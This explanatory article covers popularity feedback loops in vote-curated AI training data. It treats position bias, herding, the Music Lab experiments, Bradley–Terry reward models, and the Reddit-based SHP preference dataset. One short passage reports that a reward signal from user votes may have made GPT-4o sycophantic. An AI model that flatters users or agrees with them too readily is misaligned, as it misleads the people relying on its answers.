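# Popularity feedback loops in training and preference data selected by votes

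## How votes enter training data and how popularity feeds on itself

Anyone who trains an AI model has to choose which examples it learns from, and votes are a cheap way to choose because most voters work for free. Upvotes on the discussion site Reddit, stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, likes on generated images and head-to-head votes between chatbots all record what people approved of. *Vote-curated data* means training examples or preference labels selected, weighted or ordered using such votes.

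People can vote only on what they see. An item's *exposure* is the number of times it appears before people who could vote on it. Many sites list their most popular items first, so votes raise an item's exposure, and the added exposure brings it more votes. This is a *popularity feedback loop*. A small early lead, perhaps due to the hour the item was posted, can grow into a large one, and someone who later collects the scores for training can't easily tell it from a lead earned on merit.

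### Choosing examples and labelling answers

Votes enter training at two points. The first is when developers filter the large body of text that a language model initially trains on. Some dataset builders have selected web pages by the votes on Reddit posts that linked to them, and others have selected code by its GitHub stars. They include only the items above a cut-off and leave the scores themselves out of the training text.

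Later in training, votes serve as labels. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the one people preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to collect such judgements. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side. Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, does the same and allows a tie. Other services put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer, and the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures and learns from the one the user picks. Some developers make pairs from existing votes by comparing the scores of two Reddit comments. The label shows only that people liked one response better than the other, so the preferred response can still be wrong.

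Developers commonly use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a model that scores responses and whose scores then steer the training of another model. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links pairwise votes to scores. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i$, or equivalently a score $r_i$ with $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

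Suppose 75 of 100 voters prefer answer A to answer B. Then A is three times as strong as B, and their scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. Lambert explains that to train the reward model, a developer modifies a language model to output a single number and runs both responses through it. The two scores imply a probability that people would prefer the response they chose, and the developer adjusts the model to make the negative logarithm of that probability small. This penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.29 when the chosen response leads by 1.10.

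The formula has no term for exposure, so three votes out of four give the same gap of 1.10 as 75 out of 100, although the standard error is about 1.15 in the small sample and 0.23 in the large one. If somebody builds the pair by comparing the vote totals of two items that had unequal exposure, the reward model learns to score the more visible item higher.

Votes can also become rewards more directly. OpenAI added a reward signal from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025. The company later wrote that this change, combined with others, may have helped make the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too much.

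### The loop, step by step

People look mostly at the top of a list, and some of them vote. The site then re-sorts the list by votes, which determines what the next visitors see. Eventually a dataset builder copies the items with their scores, keeps those above a cut-off or pairs high-scoring items with low-scoring ones, and trains a model on the result. Users of that model post its output on the web, where it can collect votes and enter the next builder's dataset.

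Online shops have a more direct feedback loop, with no dataset builder in between. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) describe it at the retailer Zalando in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*. Customers give the most attention to products near the top, the company retrains its ranking model on their clicks, and the retrained model tends to put the same products near the top again.

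Model output can return to the training pool on a large scale. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many dataset builders use. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised, up from almost nothing before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the domains with the weakest links to the rest of the web and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a popularity filter that favours well-known sites would exclude a good deal of this text. The estimate does not measure votes on the pages.

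### Why an item leads

An item can lead in votes because people like it more, because more people saw it, or because people copied earlier votes, and the vote total does not separate these causes.

Votes per view is the cleanest measure of how much people like an item. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, use the term "appeal" for the chance that a person who sees an item votes for it. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to recommend science stories. In one group, each person saw the stories in a new random order, so no story had a lasting advantage from its position. Appeal varied by about a factor of four among the stories. Outside experiments, view counts are usually missing, so five votes on an article may come from 5 viewers or from 500, as Stoddard (2015) points out in *Popularity and Quality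 in Social News Aggregators*.

*Position bias* is the tendency to view and vote on items near the top of a list, regardless of their quality. In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, a story at the top drew about five times as much attention as one lower down. Stoddard used a natural experiment on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, selecting articles that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes within half an hour of posting. The page each article landed on depended on the scores and ages of the other articles in the ranking at that moment. Articles that landed on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those on the second page.

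Dzhoha and colleagues tried to remove position bias from Zalando's ranking model by training it to separate the effect of a product's position from its relevance. They then tested it against the old model on live customers for several weeks. The average popularity of the top six recommendations fell by 5.7%, and the share of the catalogue that accounts for a tenth of all interactions rose by 3.1%. Sales and engagement did not change significantly. Position had therefore caused some of the concentration on popular products, though this correction removed only a modest amount of it.

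*Herding* is a change in a person's vote caused by seeing how others have voted. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to separate it from position and quality in 120 question-and-answer communities on StackExchange. They model the log-odds that a vote on an answer is positive as

$$q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1 + D}$$

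where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $R$ the share of its earlier votes that were positive, $L$ its relative length and $D$ its rank on the page. A large $\lambda$ means strong herding and a large $\beta$ means strong position bias. The two reinforce each other, since a high position brings early votes, and visible early votes bring agreement that keeps the answer high.

They use the coefficients to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had the same rank and an even split of earlier votes. In 79% of the communities, the corrected ranking matched the tone of readers' comments better than the raw vote ranking did. The agreement was still poor. In the politics community, for example, the rank correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.17. Comment tone is also only a rough measure of quality, and the data exclude people who read an answer but didn't vote.

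Some apparent herding may occur because visible popularity affects which items people try, rather than how they judge them. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed Music Lab, an experiment in which about 14,000 visitors could play and download 48 unknown songs, with or without seeing earlier download counts. They concluded that the counts influenced which songs people played but had no effect on whether people downloaded a song after hearing it. Part of the evidence is indirect and comes from a simulation in which social influence affected only which songs people played. The simulation produced a level of inequality in downloads close to that in the experiment.

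The loop could be stronger if AI agents cast the votes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models, each playing thousands of listeners who picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended what they liked. Seeing running counts shifted the agents' recommendations away from the same model's independent choices about nine times as much as it shifted humans' when the list was randomly ordered, and about four times as much when it was sorted by count (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions). These multiples are rough because reading lyrics is a different task from hearing songs. The models varied a lot. In the sorted list, GPT-5 nearly matched the humans, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

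### A worked example

How badly exposure can swamp liking depends on how fast attention falls down the list. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, use a rule that fits the usage logs of AltaVista, an early search engine:

$$\text{views at rank } k = \text{views at rank } 1 \times k^{-3/2}$$

The curve is smoother than the data because the logs recorded views for groups of ten results, and researchers extrapolated from those to single ranks.

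If the item at rank 1 gets 1,000 views, the item at rank 10 gets about 32. An item that 10% of viewers approve of would then collect 100 votes at rank 1, while an item that 20% approve of would collect about 6 at rank 10. The item with half the approval rate would get about 16 times as many votes.

| Rank | Views | Votes if 10% approve | Votes if 20% approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
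| 2 | 354 | 35 | 71 |
| 5 | 89 | 9 | 18 |
| 7 | 54 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | 44 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 32 | 3 | 6 |

Even at rank 2, the item that 20% of viewers approve would get only 71 votes, while the item that 10% approve gets 100 at rank 1. Suppose a dataset builder keeps everything with at least 10 votes. The builder includes the 10% item at rank 1 and excludes the 20% item at rank 10, which would have passed at rank 7 but not at rank 8. An item that only 1% of viewers approve would pass at rank 1. If the builder instead makes a preference pair from the two vote totals, the less-liked item is wrongly labeled as preferred. Because the site sorts by votes, the order stays the same in the next round, and after ten such rounds the leader has 1,000 votes and the other item has about 63.

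If the builder has the view counts, dividing votes by views restores the right order, 0.10 against 0.20. But six votes from 32 viewers are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 9% to 35%, so the builder still could not be confident that the item lower in the list is better until more people had seen it. Random promotion is meant to provide that exposure by placing randomly chosen items that few or no people have seen higher in a list than their votes would.

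The result depends heavily on how steeply views fall with position. With the fivefold difference that Lerman and Hogg measured, the lower item would get 200 views and 40 votes. Both items would then pass the cut-off of 10, but a label based on total votes would still favour the wrong one.

### Concentration, and what it can't prove

*Concentration* means inequality in exposure or votes among items. The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of all votes that goes to the leading item or the leading few. The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. It is 0 when every item has the same number of votes and approaches 1 when a single item among many has them all:

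$$G = \frac{\text{sum of the gaps between every pair of items}}{\text{number of items} \times \text{total votes}}$$

Take five items with 70, 10, 10, 5 and 5 votes. The top share is 70%. Among the ten pairs, two have a gap of 60, two a gap of 65, four a gap of 5 and two no gap, which adds up to 270. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives a Gini of 0.54. (With only five items the maximum is 0.8.)

A Gini coefficient like 0.54 does not prove bias, because better items may deserve more votes. The fair baseline is the coefficient the same items would have under equal exposure, which is rarely zero. In the Music Lab data that Krumme and colleagues used, the coefficient was 0.20 when visitors saw the songs in random order without counts, and averaged 0.51 when the site showed the counts and sorted by them. The coefficient also does not show which items won. Lerman and Hogg ran their popularity-sorted list twice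 with separate groups of people and got the same coefficient both times, but different stories received the most votes.

There is decent evidence that popular things are often better. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) reports that in many recommendation datasets more popular items have higher average ratings, although people mostly rate what they have already chosen. Stoddard estimated the score each article would have received under equal exposure and compared it with the actual score. The rank correlation ran from 0.54 on Reddit's world news forum to 0.80 on Hacker News, higher than the gap between page one and page two might suggest. But users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study and only 1,500 reached the main ranking, so the result covers articles that had already had some attention and leaves out the ignored ones, which a popularity loop would hurt.

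Some reliance on popularity can help. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated users who sometimes choose by popularity rank and otherwise choose in proportion to true quality. The average quality of what users chose was about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 with no popularity-based choices, and 0.50 with only popularity-based choices. The best mix used popularity for about 40% of choices, with attention inversely proportional to rank. When attention was inversely proportional to the square of rank, the list settled early on items that had been lucky at the start, and average quality was lower. AltaVista's exponent of 3/2 lies between these two cases. The simulation favors popularity in one respect, because its quality-based choices range over every item, including those at the bottom that real visitors seldom reach.

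Whether sorting by popularity is a good idea also depends on the goal. In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, it put more of the appealing stories near the top than sorting by most recent vote did, but the resulting vote totals tracked appeal less accurately. A site that wants satisfied readers could reasonably accept less accurate totals, but they are a problem for a dataset builder who uses them to measure quality.

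## Experiments that changed early votes or the order of a list

In an experiment, researchers can show the same post to a fresh set of visitors to see whether it gets as many votes again, which they can't do on a real website, where each post has only one history. They can also assign early votes at random or shuffle the list, so that an item's head start is unrelated to its quality.

### One list of songs, eight histories

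In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the Music Lab experiment to compare how popular the same 48 songs became in several separate histories. Visitors, most of whom came from Bolt, a website for teenagers and young adults, picked songs from a menu of bands and titles. They rated each song they played before deciding whether to download it. The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads.

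The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, which saw no download counts. The others went into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. If a song did much better in one world than in another, the difference therefore can't come from the song or from the kind of people who heard it.

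The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. The first, with 7,149 participants, showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person, so only the download counts differed between the groups. The second, with 7,192 participants, showed them in a single column. The site sorted this column by downloads in the eight worlds and put it in random order for the independent group.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. They were also less predictable. To measure this, the researchers took the gap between a song's download shares in two worlds, averaged it over all pairs of worlds, and then averaged over songs. A song with 1%, 2% and 6% of the downloads in three worlds has gaps of 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, for an average of 3.3. Two groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers got a baseline by repeatedly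 splitting the independent group in half. Krumme and colleagues give these values:

| Layout | Gini, no counts | Gini, visible counts | Average gap, no counts | Average gap, visible counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column, sorted by downloads if counts were visible | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a gap of 1.3 percentage points is more than half that average. The median visitor played one song and downloaded none, so small differences in what people tried first could matter a lot.

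The grid experiment isolates the effect of visible counts. The effect was much larger in the column experiment, but that experiment changed the counts and the order together. The two experiments also drew participants from different parts of Bolt's audience (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), although Salganik and colleagues doubted that this mattered much. To measure how much of the larger effect came from sorting, they would have needed another group that saw the songs sorted by downloads with the counts hidden.

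### Sorting by votes that nobody can see

Lerman and Hogg tested this missing condition with science stories in place of songs. Participants saw no vote counts, and the researchers did not tell them how the list was ordered. Each person saw 100 stories in one of five orders and recommended the ones that seemed important. One order ranked stories by how recently someone had recommended them, with the latest on top. The researchers ran this order and the popularity order twice each, with different people each time.

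The table compares the votes under each order with the stories' appeal:

| Order of the list | People | Correlation of votes with appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Random for each person | 199 | used to measure appeal |
| Most recent vote first | 286 and 193 | 0.69 and 0.70 |
| Most votes first | 174 and 228 | 0.53 and 0.56 |
| Same order for everyone | 217 | 0.36 |
| That order reversed | 221 | 0.35 |

The popularity order did better than an arbitrary fixed order, so early votes contained some information about appeal. But after about 50 people, the order had almost stopped changing. From then on it worked much like a fixed list, and a more appealing story lower down had little chance of reaching the top. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, Lerman and Hogg found a correlation of only 0.34 between the vote totals in the two popularity runs, which is weak enough to have arisen by chance.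 The correlation between the two recent-vote runs was 0.81.

Position bias alone can make the results of a vote-sorted list unequal and unpredictable, even if nobody knows how others voted. Visible counts also seem to have an effect of their own, because they raised inequality in the Music Lab grid even though positions there were random.

The 199 people in the random group cast about 19 votes per story, so the appeal scores are noisy and all the correlations in the table are probably too low. The researchers also left out more than 40% of the people who finished the task, mostly because they had recommended more than 20 stories and seemed to be rushing, although real websites count careless votes too.

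### Votes that people can see

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested herding by faking the first vote on comments at a news site similar to Reddit. They could not name the site for legal reasons, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. As soon as users posted comments, the researchers randomly gave 4,049 of them a fake up-vote and 1,942 a fake down-vote, and left 95,290 without one, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

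The fake up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote the comment, so a 5% chance would become 6.6%. Later viewers did not correct the false vote by down-voting more often, and the comments' final scores were on average 25% higher than the control group's.

The fake down-vote had no clear effect on the average final score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people also down-voted the comment, while others up-voted it to correct a score they thought unfair, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. The average can therefore hide comments whose scores did fall because of the fake vote. The researchers also checked whether the fake votes merely attracted different voters. The votes did draw attention and bring more people to vote, but the same groups of users also became more likely to up-vote, so at least part of the effect was a change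 of opinion.

The first vote was random, so it was unrelated to the comment's quality. The 32% is a better measure of herding than the 25% because it covers one person's reaction to one visible vote. The 25% includes everything that happened afterwards, including any extra attention the comment received.

Glenski and Weninger gave random votes to Reddit posts and followed 93,019 posts for four days, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. Posts with a random up-vote finished 11% higher than the control group, at a little over 32 points, so one extra vote added about three points to the final score. A random down-vote lowered the final score by 5%. Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference. When they did the same with comments, a down-vote lowered the final score by 37% and an up-vote did not raise it, which is close to the opposite of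 what Muchnik and colleagues found.

The tendency to correct unfair down-votes may therefore depend on the community, and also on how items are ranked. Reddit orders items partly by votes, so a down-vote there can reduce the number of people who see an item as well as lower their opinion of it, and the people who would have corrected the score may never see it. These effects cannot be separated by an experiment that only adds a vote and measures the final score.

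Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tried to separate them by showing vote counts on their science stories and correcting for position with a statistical model. They write the chance of a vote as

$$P(\text{vote for story } s \text{ at position } p) = r_s \, v_p$$

where $r_s$ is the story's appeal and $v_p$ the chance that people look at that position. They estimated both from the random order without counts, and attributed any remaining change to the counts. Visible counts affected a story's votes about half as much as its position did, and about half as much as its content did. These effects also tended to push in the same direction, because stories in good positions had higher counts.

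Hogg and Lerman also found that people recommended 66% of the stories they opened when they saw counts, and 50% when they didn't. They conclude that the counts changed people's judgement of the stories. But people opened fewer articles when they saw counts, so they may have been choosing better ones. Also, only 816 of the 3,498 people in these experiments opened any article. Krumme and colleagues found no such change in judgement among Music Lab's listeners. This may be because a download gives the listener a song to keep, while a recommendation takes little effort and mainly serves other people. If so, upvotes are more open to herding than downloads.

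Visible popularity can also affect what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues set up 128 small image markets for 1,008 participants. Each participant saw up to 12 black-and-white pixel images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market. Only the most recent images stayed available, so participants could look at all of them. In half of the markets, they also saw how often earlier participants had picked each image.

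People's choices were spread less evenly across the images when they could see popularity information, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61 without it. Using a model, the researchers estimated that about 26% of choices followed popularity when the numbers were visible, compared with 5% when they were not. Most of this increase replaced random choices, and the share of choices based on the image itself fell only from 49% to 45%. With popularity information, people also made smaller changes to the images they picked, and the images within a market were more alike. For most of the experiment, outside raters found these images less attractive and less creative than images from markets without popularity information. This gap narrowed or reversed near the end, but the reversal could be due to chance. The researchers had asked participants to make images that others would pick, so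 participants had a stronger reason to watch the numbers than most voters do.

### How much better the better answer has to be

Songs and news stories have no correct ranking, so an unexpected winner might only reflect taste. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020), Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues used questions with right answers, such as the number of dots in a picture or the ratio of two areas. They divided about 1,800 people into three groups. The first group wrote down their own guesses. The second chose the better of two randomly generated answers, shown one above the other. The third did the same, but the researchers falsely told them that the top answer was the more popular, when they had picked it at random.

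People chose the top answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% of the time with it. The 52% shows a small position bias. The top answer was in the same place for both groups, so the extra seven points come from the label.

The researchers model the choice as

$$P(\text{top answer}) = \frac{r}{2} + (1 - r)\,[\,p + (1 - p)\,s\,]$$

Here $r$ is the chance that a person picks at random, $p$ is the chance that they take the top answer whatever it is, and $s$ is the chance that the top answer is closer to their private guess than the other answer is. The better answer is the one that more people's guesses are close to.

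Now suppose a site sorts the two answers by votes and the worse one gets an early lead. The better answer, in second place, can catch up only if it still wins more than half of the new votes. Let $q$ be the share of people whose own guess is closer to the better answer. Random picks split evenly and so don't affect who is gaining, which leaves the condition

$$(1 - p)\,q > \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{2(1 - p)}$$

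The experiment gives an idea of the size of $p$. Since the answers were in random order, $s$ averages one half, and a 59% rate for the top answer implies a $p$ of 0.18 if nobody picks at random. The threshold for $q$ is then about 0.61. If 65% of people's guesses favour the better answer, it gets 53% of new votes even from second place and will eventually lead. If only 58% favour it, the worse answer keeps 52% of new votes as long as it is on top, although the better answer would get 66% if it were there. In that case early luck can decide the ranking permanently. Without the label, $p$ is about 0.04 and the threshold falls to 0.52, so hiding the popularity label would remove most of the problem for two answers. (If some people do pick at random, $p$ has to be larger to produce the same 59%, and the threshold rises.)

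Burghardt and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in simulations. No participant's choice affected what the next participant saw, so they did not observe a real crowd settling on a worse answer. They also proposed ranking answers by estimated quality, corrected for people's preference for the top answer. In simulations with two answers, this did at least as well as sorting by popularity or by most recent vote. The method requires a reasonable model of how people choose, which is easier to get for judgments about dots in a picture than for judgments about essays.

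Real answers to questions are longer than a single number, and there are often more than two. *The myopia of crowds* analyzed five years of activity in 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that voters relied more on an answer's place on the page and its relative length as the number of answers grew, perhaps because comparing them all takes too much effort. People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. These data are observational, so later voters may differ from earlier ones in other ways. Still, the results suggest that the 59% from a choice between two numbers could understate the problem on a page with many answers.

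### Do good items win in the end?

For the best and worst items, the experiments support the common argument that luck matters early on but quality wins once enough people have voted. In Music Lab, the songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in any world, and the worst songs rarely did very well. Songs in between could finish almost anywhere. The best songs' share of downloads varied more between worlds than that of any other songs, so Salganik and colleagues could predict that such a song would do fairly well, but not whether it would be a big hit.

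Lerman and Hogg saw a similar pattern when stories were ordered by popularity. The less appealing stories got about equally few votes in both runs, while the totals for the most appealing ones varied a lot.

Salganik and Watts ran an experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They let real download counts build up and then inverted them, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real because people downloaded the apparent hits and neglected the apparent failures. The very best songs recovered their popularity over time, but most of the others did not return to their earlier levels. People also downloaded fewer songs overall than they did when shown true counts.

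*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation for recoveries of this kind. Many people may follow the crowd, but if enough others resist and choose what they think is best, they make the better option more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. This could carry the better option from a small minority into the lead. The threshold in Burghardt and colleagues' model fits with this explanation. Resistance is enough only if the better option is clearly better. Middling items have many close rivals, which is probably why they are the ones that get stuck.

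More votes can improve a popularity ranking on average and still leave many songs in places they would not hold in another run. Krumme and colleagues simulated the Music Lab column of songs sorted by popularity for 100,000 plays, about 40 times as many as in one world of the real experiment. The average difference in a song's download share between worlds fell only from 1.2 percentage points to 0.8, whereas without social influence it fell almost to zero. Downloads also became more unequal across songs, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.52 to 0.69. The number of downloads per 100 plays rose from about 39 to 51, which suggests that listeners were finding better songs.

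None of these researchers trained a model on the votes they collected, but their results suggest which vote-curated data to trust. A dataset builder who keeps only items above a cut-off will probably include most of the best ones and exclude most of the worst, but luck will strongly affect which middling items are kept. Preference pairs are more reliable when the two items differ greatly in quality. If they are similar in quality, the label may mostly reflect which one got ahead first, even if the gap in votes is large.

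Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, show that sorting by popularity can also systematically favour one kind of item. This matters because a builder with many pairs could tolerate purely random errors, which would blur what the reward model learns without pushing it consistently toward anything. Their example has 20 news sources, each leaning left or right. Some readers prefer one side, some prefer the other, and the rest click mostly on whatever is near the top. If only three sources lean left, left-leaning readers concentrate their clicks on those three and push them up the list, where they also attract the indifferent readers. If 17 sources lean left, the same readers' clicks are spread too thinly to push any of them far.

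In the simulations with equally many readers on each side, the class with fewer sources always got more total clicks than the class with more sources. The effect was stronger when more of the readers were indifferent. If voters on a discussion site behave the same way, a rare style of answer with loyal fans could get more votes than an equally good but common style. Collecting more data from that site would then not remove the bias.

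## Reddit comment scores as preference labels

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford made the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) for training reward models. It contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Each pair consists of two comments that reply directly to the same post. Because the votes had already been cast, the researchers couldn't shuffle the comments or hide the scores from voters, so they used the times of the comments instead.

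### Why the later comment has to win

Earlier comments tend to have higher scores because more people have had the chance to see them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset therefore labels a comment as preferred only if it scored higher than the other comment in the pair and was posted later. It excludes pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because visibility could explain the lead.

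The argument is easy to write down. Let $s$ be a comment's score and $n$ the number of people who saw it:

$$\text{if } n_{\text{later}} \le n_{\text{earlier}} \text{ and } s_{\text{later}} > s_{\text{earlier}}, \text{ then } \frac{s_{\text{later}}}{n_{\text{later}}} > \frac{s_{\text{earlier}}}{n_{\text{earlier}}}$$

If the later comment had no more views than the earlier one, it got more approval per view, so people probably liked it better. Sorting by votes can break that condition. If the first few readers of a later comment happen to like it, it can move above the earlier one and get more views. In the worked example above, the item at rank 1 got 29 more votes than an item at rank 2 with twice its approval rate. Unless the earlier comment gained at least that many votes from its head start, the pair passes the rule with the wrong label.

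The dataset card that documents SHP is inconsistent about which comment in a pair must have been posted first. In its introduction, the preferred comment is the later one. The time-difference field is consistent with this, because it counts the seconds from the less preferred comment to the more preferred one and is never negative. But the list of selection criteria requires the preferred comment to be "no later than" the other.

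The data match the introduction's description, in which the preferred comment is the later one. *SHP-2*, an enlarged version of the dataset, includes a timestamped example about how to take raspberries apart. The preferred answer, with a score of 340, was posted two seconds after the rejected one, which has 166. The preferred comment is also always the later one in rows from the forum askacademia. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a study that trains models on SHP, describes the same rule. The criterion should read "no earlier than" to allow for two comments posted in the same second.

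In the raspberry example the rule does almost nothing, because the answers were posted two seconds apart and neither had a meaningful head start. The label is probably right, but the evidence is in the text of the answers rather than their timing. The preferred answer recommends an enzyme, and the rejected one is about juice stains on a dress.

### One thread, six possible pairs

Stanford chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people post questions, value helpful answers and don't rely entirely on personal experience. It used only unedited text posts from before 2023 that were not marked as adult content. It excluded posts by moderators and deleted users, and comments by either group or by the post's author. A post needed a score of at least 10 and a comment a score of at least 2. A Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes plus 1, so a comment needed at least one more upvote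 than downvotes.

A real thread from askacademia shows how the time rule works. The post is about a professor who got a joke paper, "What's the Deal With Birds?", into a dubious journal. Four of the comments have these times and scores:

| Comment | Minutes after comment 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 157 |
| 2 | 34 | 246 |
| 3 | 53 | 50 |
| 4 | 96 | 209 |

Four comments make six pairs, of which three survive:

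| Pair | Higher score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | the later one | 2 preferred to 1 |
| 1 and 3 | the earlier one | discarded |
| 1 and 4 | the later one | 4 preferred to 1 |
| 2 and 3 | the earlier one | discarded |
| 2 and 4 | the earlier one | discarded |
| 3 and 4 | the later one | 4 preferred to 3 |

Comment 2 has the highest score but is preferred in only one pair, while comment 4 is preferred in two. Comment 1 has three times the score of comment 3 but appears only as the rejected comment. None of the four gives advice. Comment 2 praises the journal's name, for example, and comment 4 is a joke about keywords. In this thread, the labels therefore measure wit more than helpfulness.

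Many of the surviving pairs also have close scores. In one pair from askacademia, the preferred comment has a score of 54 and the other, posted 12 minutes earlier, has 52. If voters liked two such comments equally, chance alone would give the gap between their scores a standard deviation of about 10.

Long threads could dominate the dataset, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of comments. A thread with 500 comments has 124,750 possible pairs. The builders collected at most 50 comments per post, so each post can supply at most 1,225 pairs before other filters. They set no similar limit per forum, and four of the 18 forums (askengineers, askculinary, askbaking and changemyview) supply 53% of all pairs.

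### Early comments as bad examples

The logic of the time rule implies a side effect, though nobody seems to have tested this on SHP.

Apart from ties in time, the first comment on a post can never be the preferred one, because there is no earlier comment for it to beat. Likewise, the last comment can never be the rejected one. Suppose a post has $n$ comments and their scores have nothing to do with when people posted them. The comment in position $k$ then outscores half of the $k-1$ comments before it and loses to half of the $n-k$ comments after it. The builders discard its other pairs. Among those that remain, the expected wins make up this share of the total:

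$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

With four equally good comments, the shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On Reddit, early comments tend to score higher, so the rule discards more pairs, but the first comment still never wins.

The time order therefore reveals the label in every pair that isn't a tie. The builders randomised which comment comes first in the file, and a reward model normally receives only the text. It may still be able to infer which comment was posted first, for example because early comments are often short or later ones respond to what others have written. Suppose 20% of the earlier comments in the pairs and 30% of the later ones contain a link, and voters don't care about links. In 24% of all pairs (0.3 × 0.8), only the preferred comment has a link, and in 14% (0.2 × 0.7), only the rejected one does. A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula would learn to add ln(0.24/0.14), or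 about 0.54, to the score of any response with a link.

This effect could be small in practice. A developer could gauge its size by training a model to guess from the text which of two comments came first, using all pairs, including the discarded ones. If the guesses are hardly better than chance, the text contains little information about comment order for a reward model to learn.

### Herding and popular posts

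Comparing comment times does not remove herding. Stanford acknowledges this on the dataset card, citing the experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues gave comments a random first vote. Reddit shows scores publicly, so the label may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. Timestamps cannot show whether a later comment has the higher score because of its quality or because of herding.

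The choice of posts also depends on votes. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a forum's top 1,000 posts, so the builders started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time in each forum. They then used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, up to 7,500 posts per forum. Comparing two comments on the same post cancels out differences in how many people saw the post, which is a strength of the design. But the questions come largely from posts that were already popular or from posts similar to them. This is probably how a thread about a joke paper got into a dataset of helpful answers. SHP has no view counts, so nobody can use it to calculate how concentrated exposure was.

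### What 72.8% accuracy measures

Stanford's *SteamSHP-XL* is a reward model with 3 billion parameters that takes a post and two responses and predicts which response people would find more helpful. Its developers trained it on SHP and on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two chatbot responses. They used 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. From SHP, they took only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice the score of the other, and no more than five pairs per post. Of the three surviving pairs in the bird thread, only the one between comments 3 and 4 meets the score requirement. Training on fewer pairs with clearer score gaps worked better than training on all pairs.

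The model picked the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy ranged from 67% on askbaking to 81% on legaladvice. Stanford's *SteamSHP-Large*, which has about a quarter as many parameters, reached 72.0%.

These results show that the text of a comment contains a good deal of information about the label. They can't show that the labels are free of popularity bias, because the Reddit test pairs come from the same forums as the training pairs and were selected under the same time rule. If the model has learned to favour signs of late posting or effects of herding, the test counts those choices as correct. The model also got 73.1% on the HH-RLHF test pairs, which don't depend on public votes, but it had trained on HH-RLHF too, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of the Reddit labels. A better test would be to train a model on SHP alone and compare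 its choices with those of people who read the two responses in random order without seeing scores.

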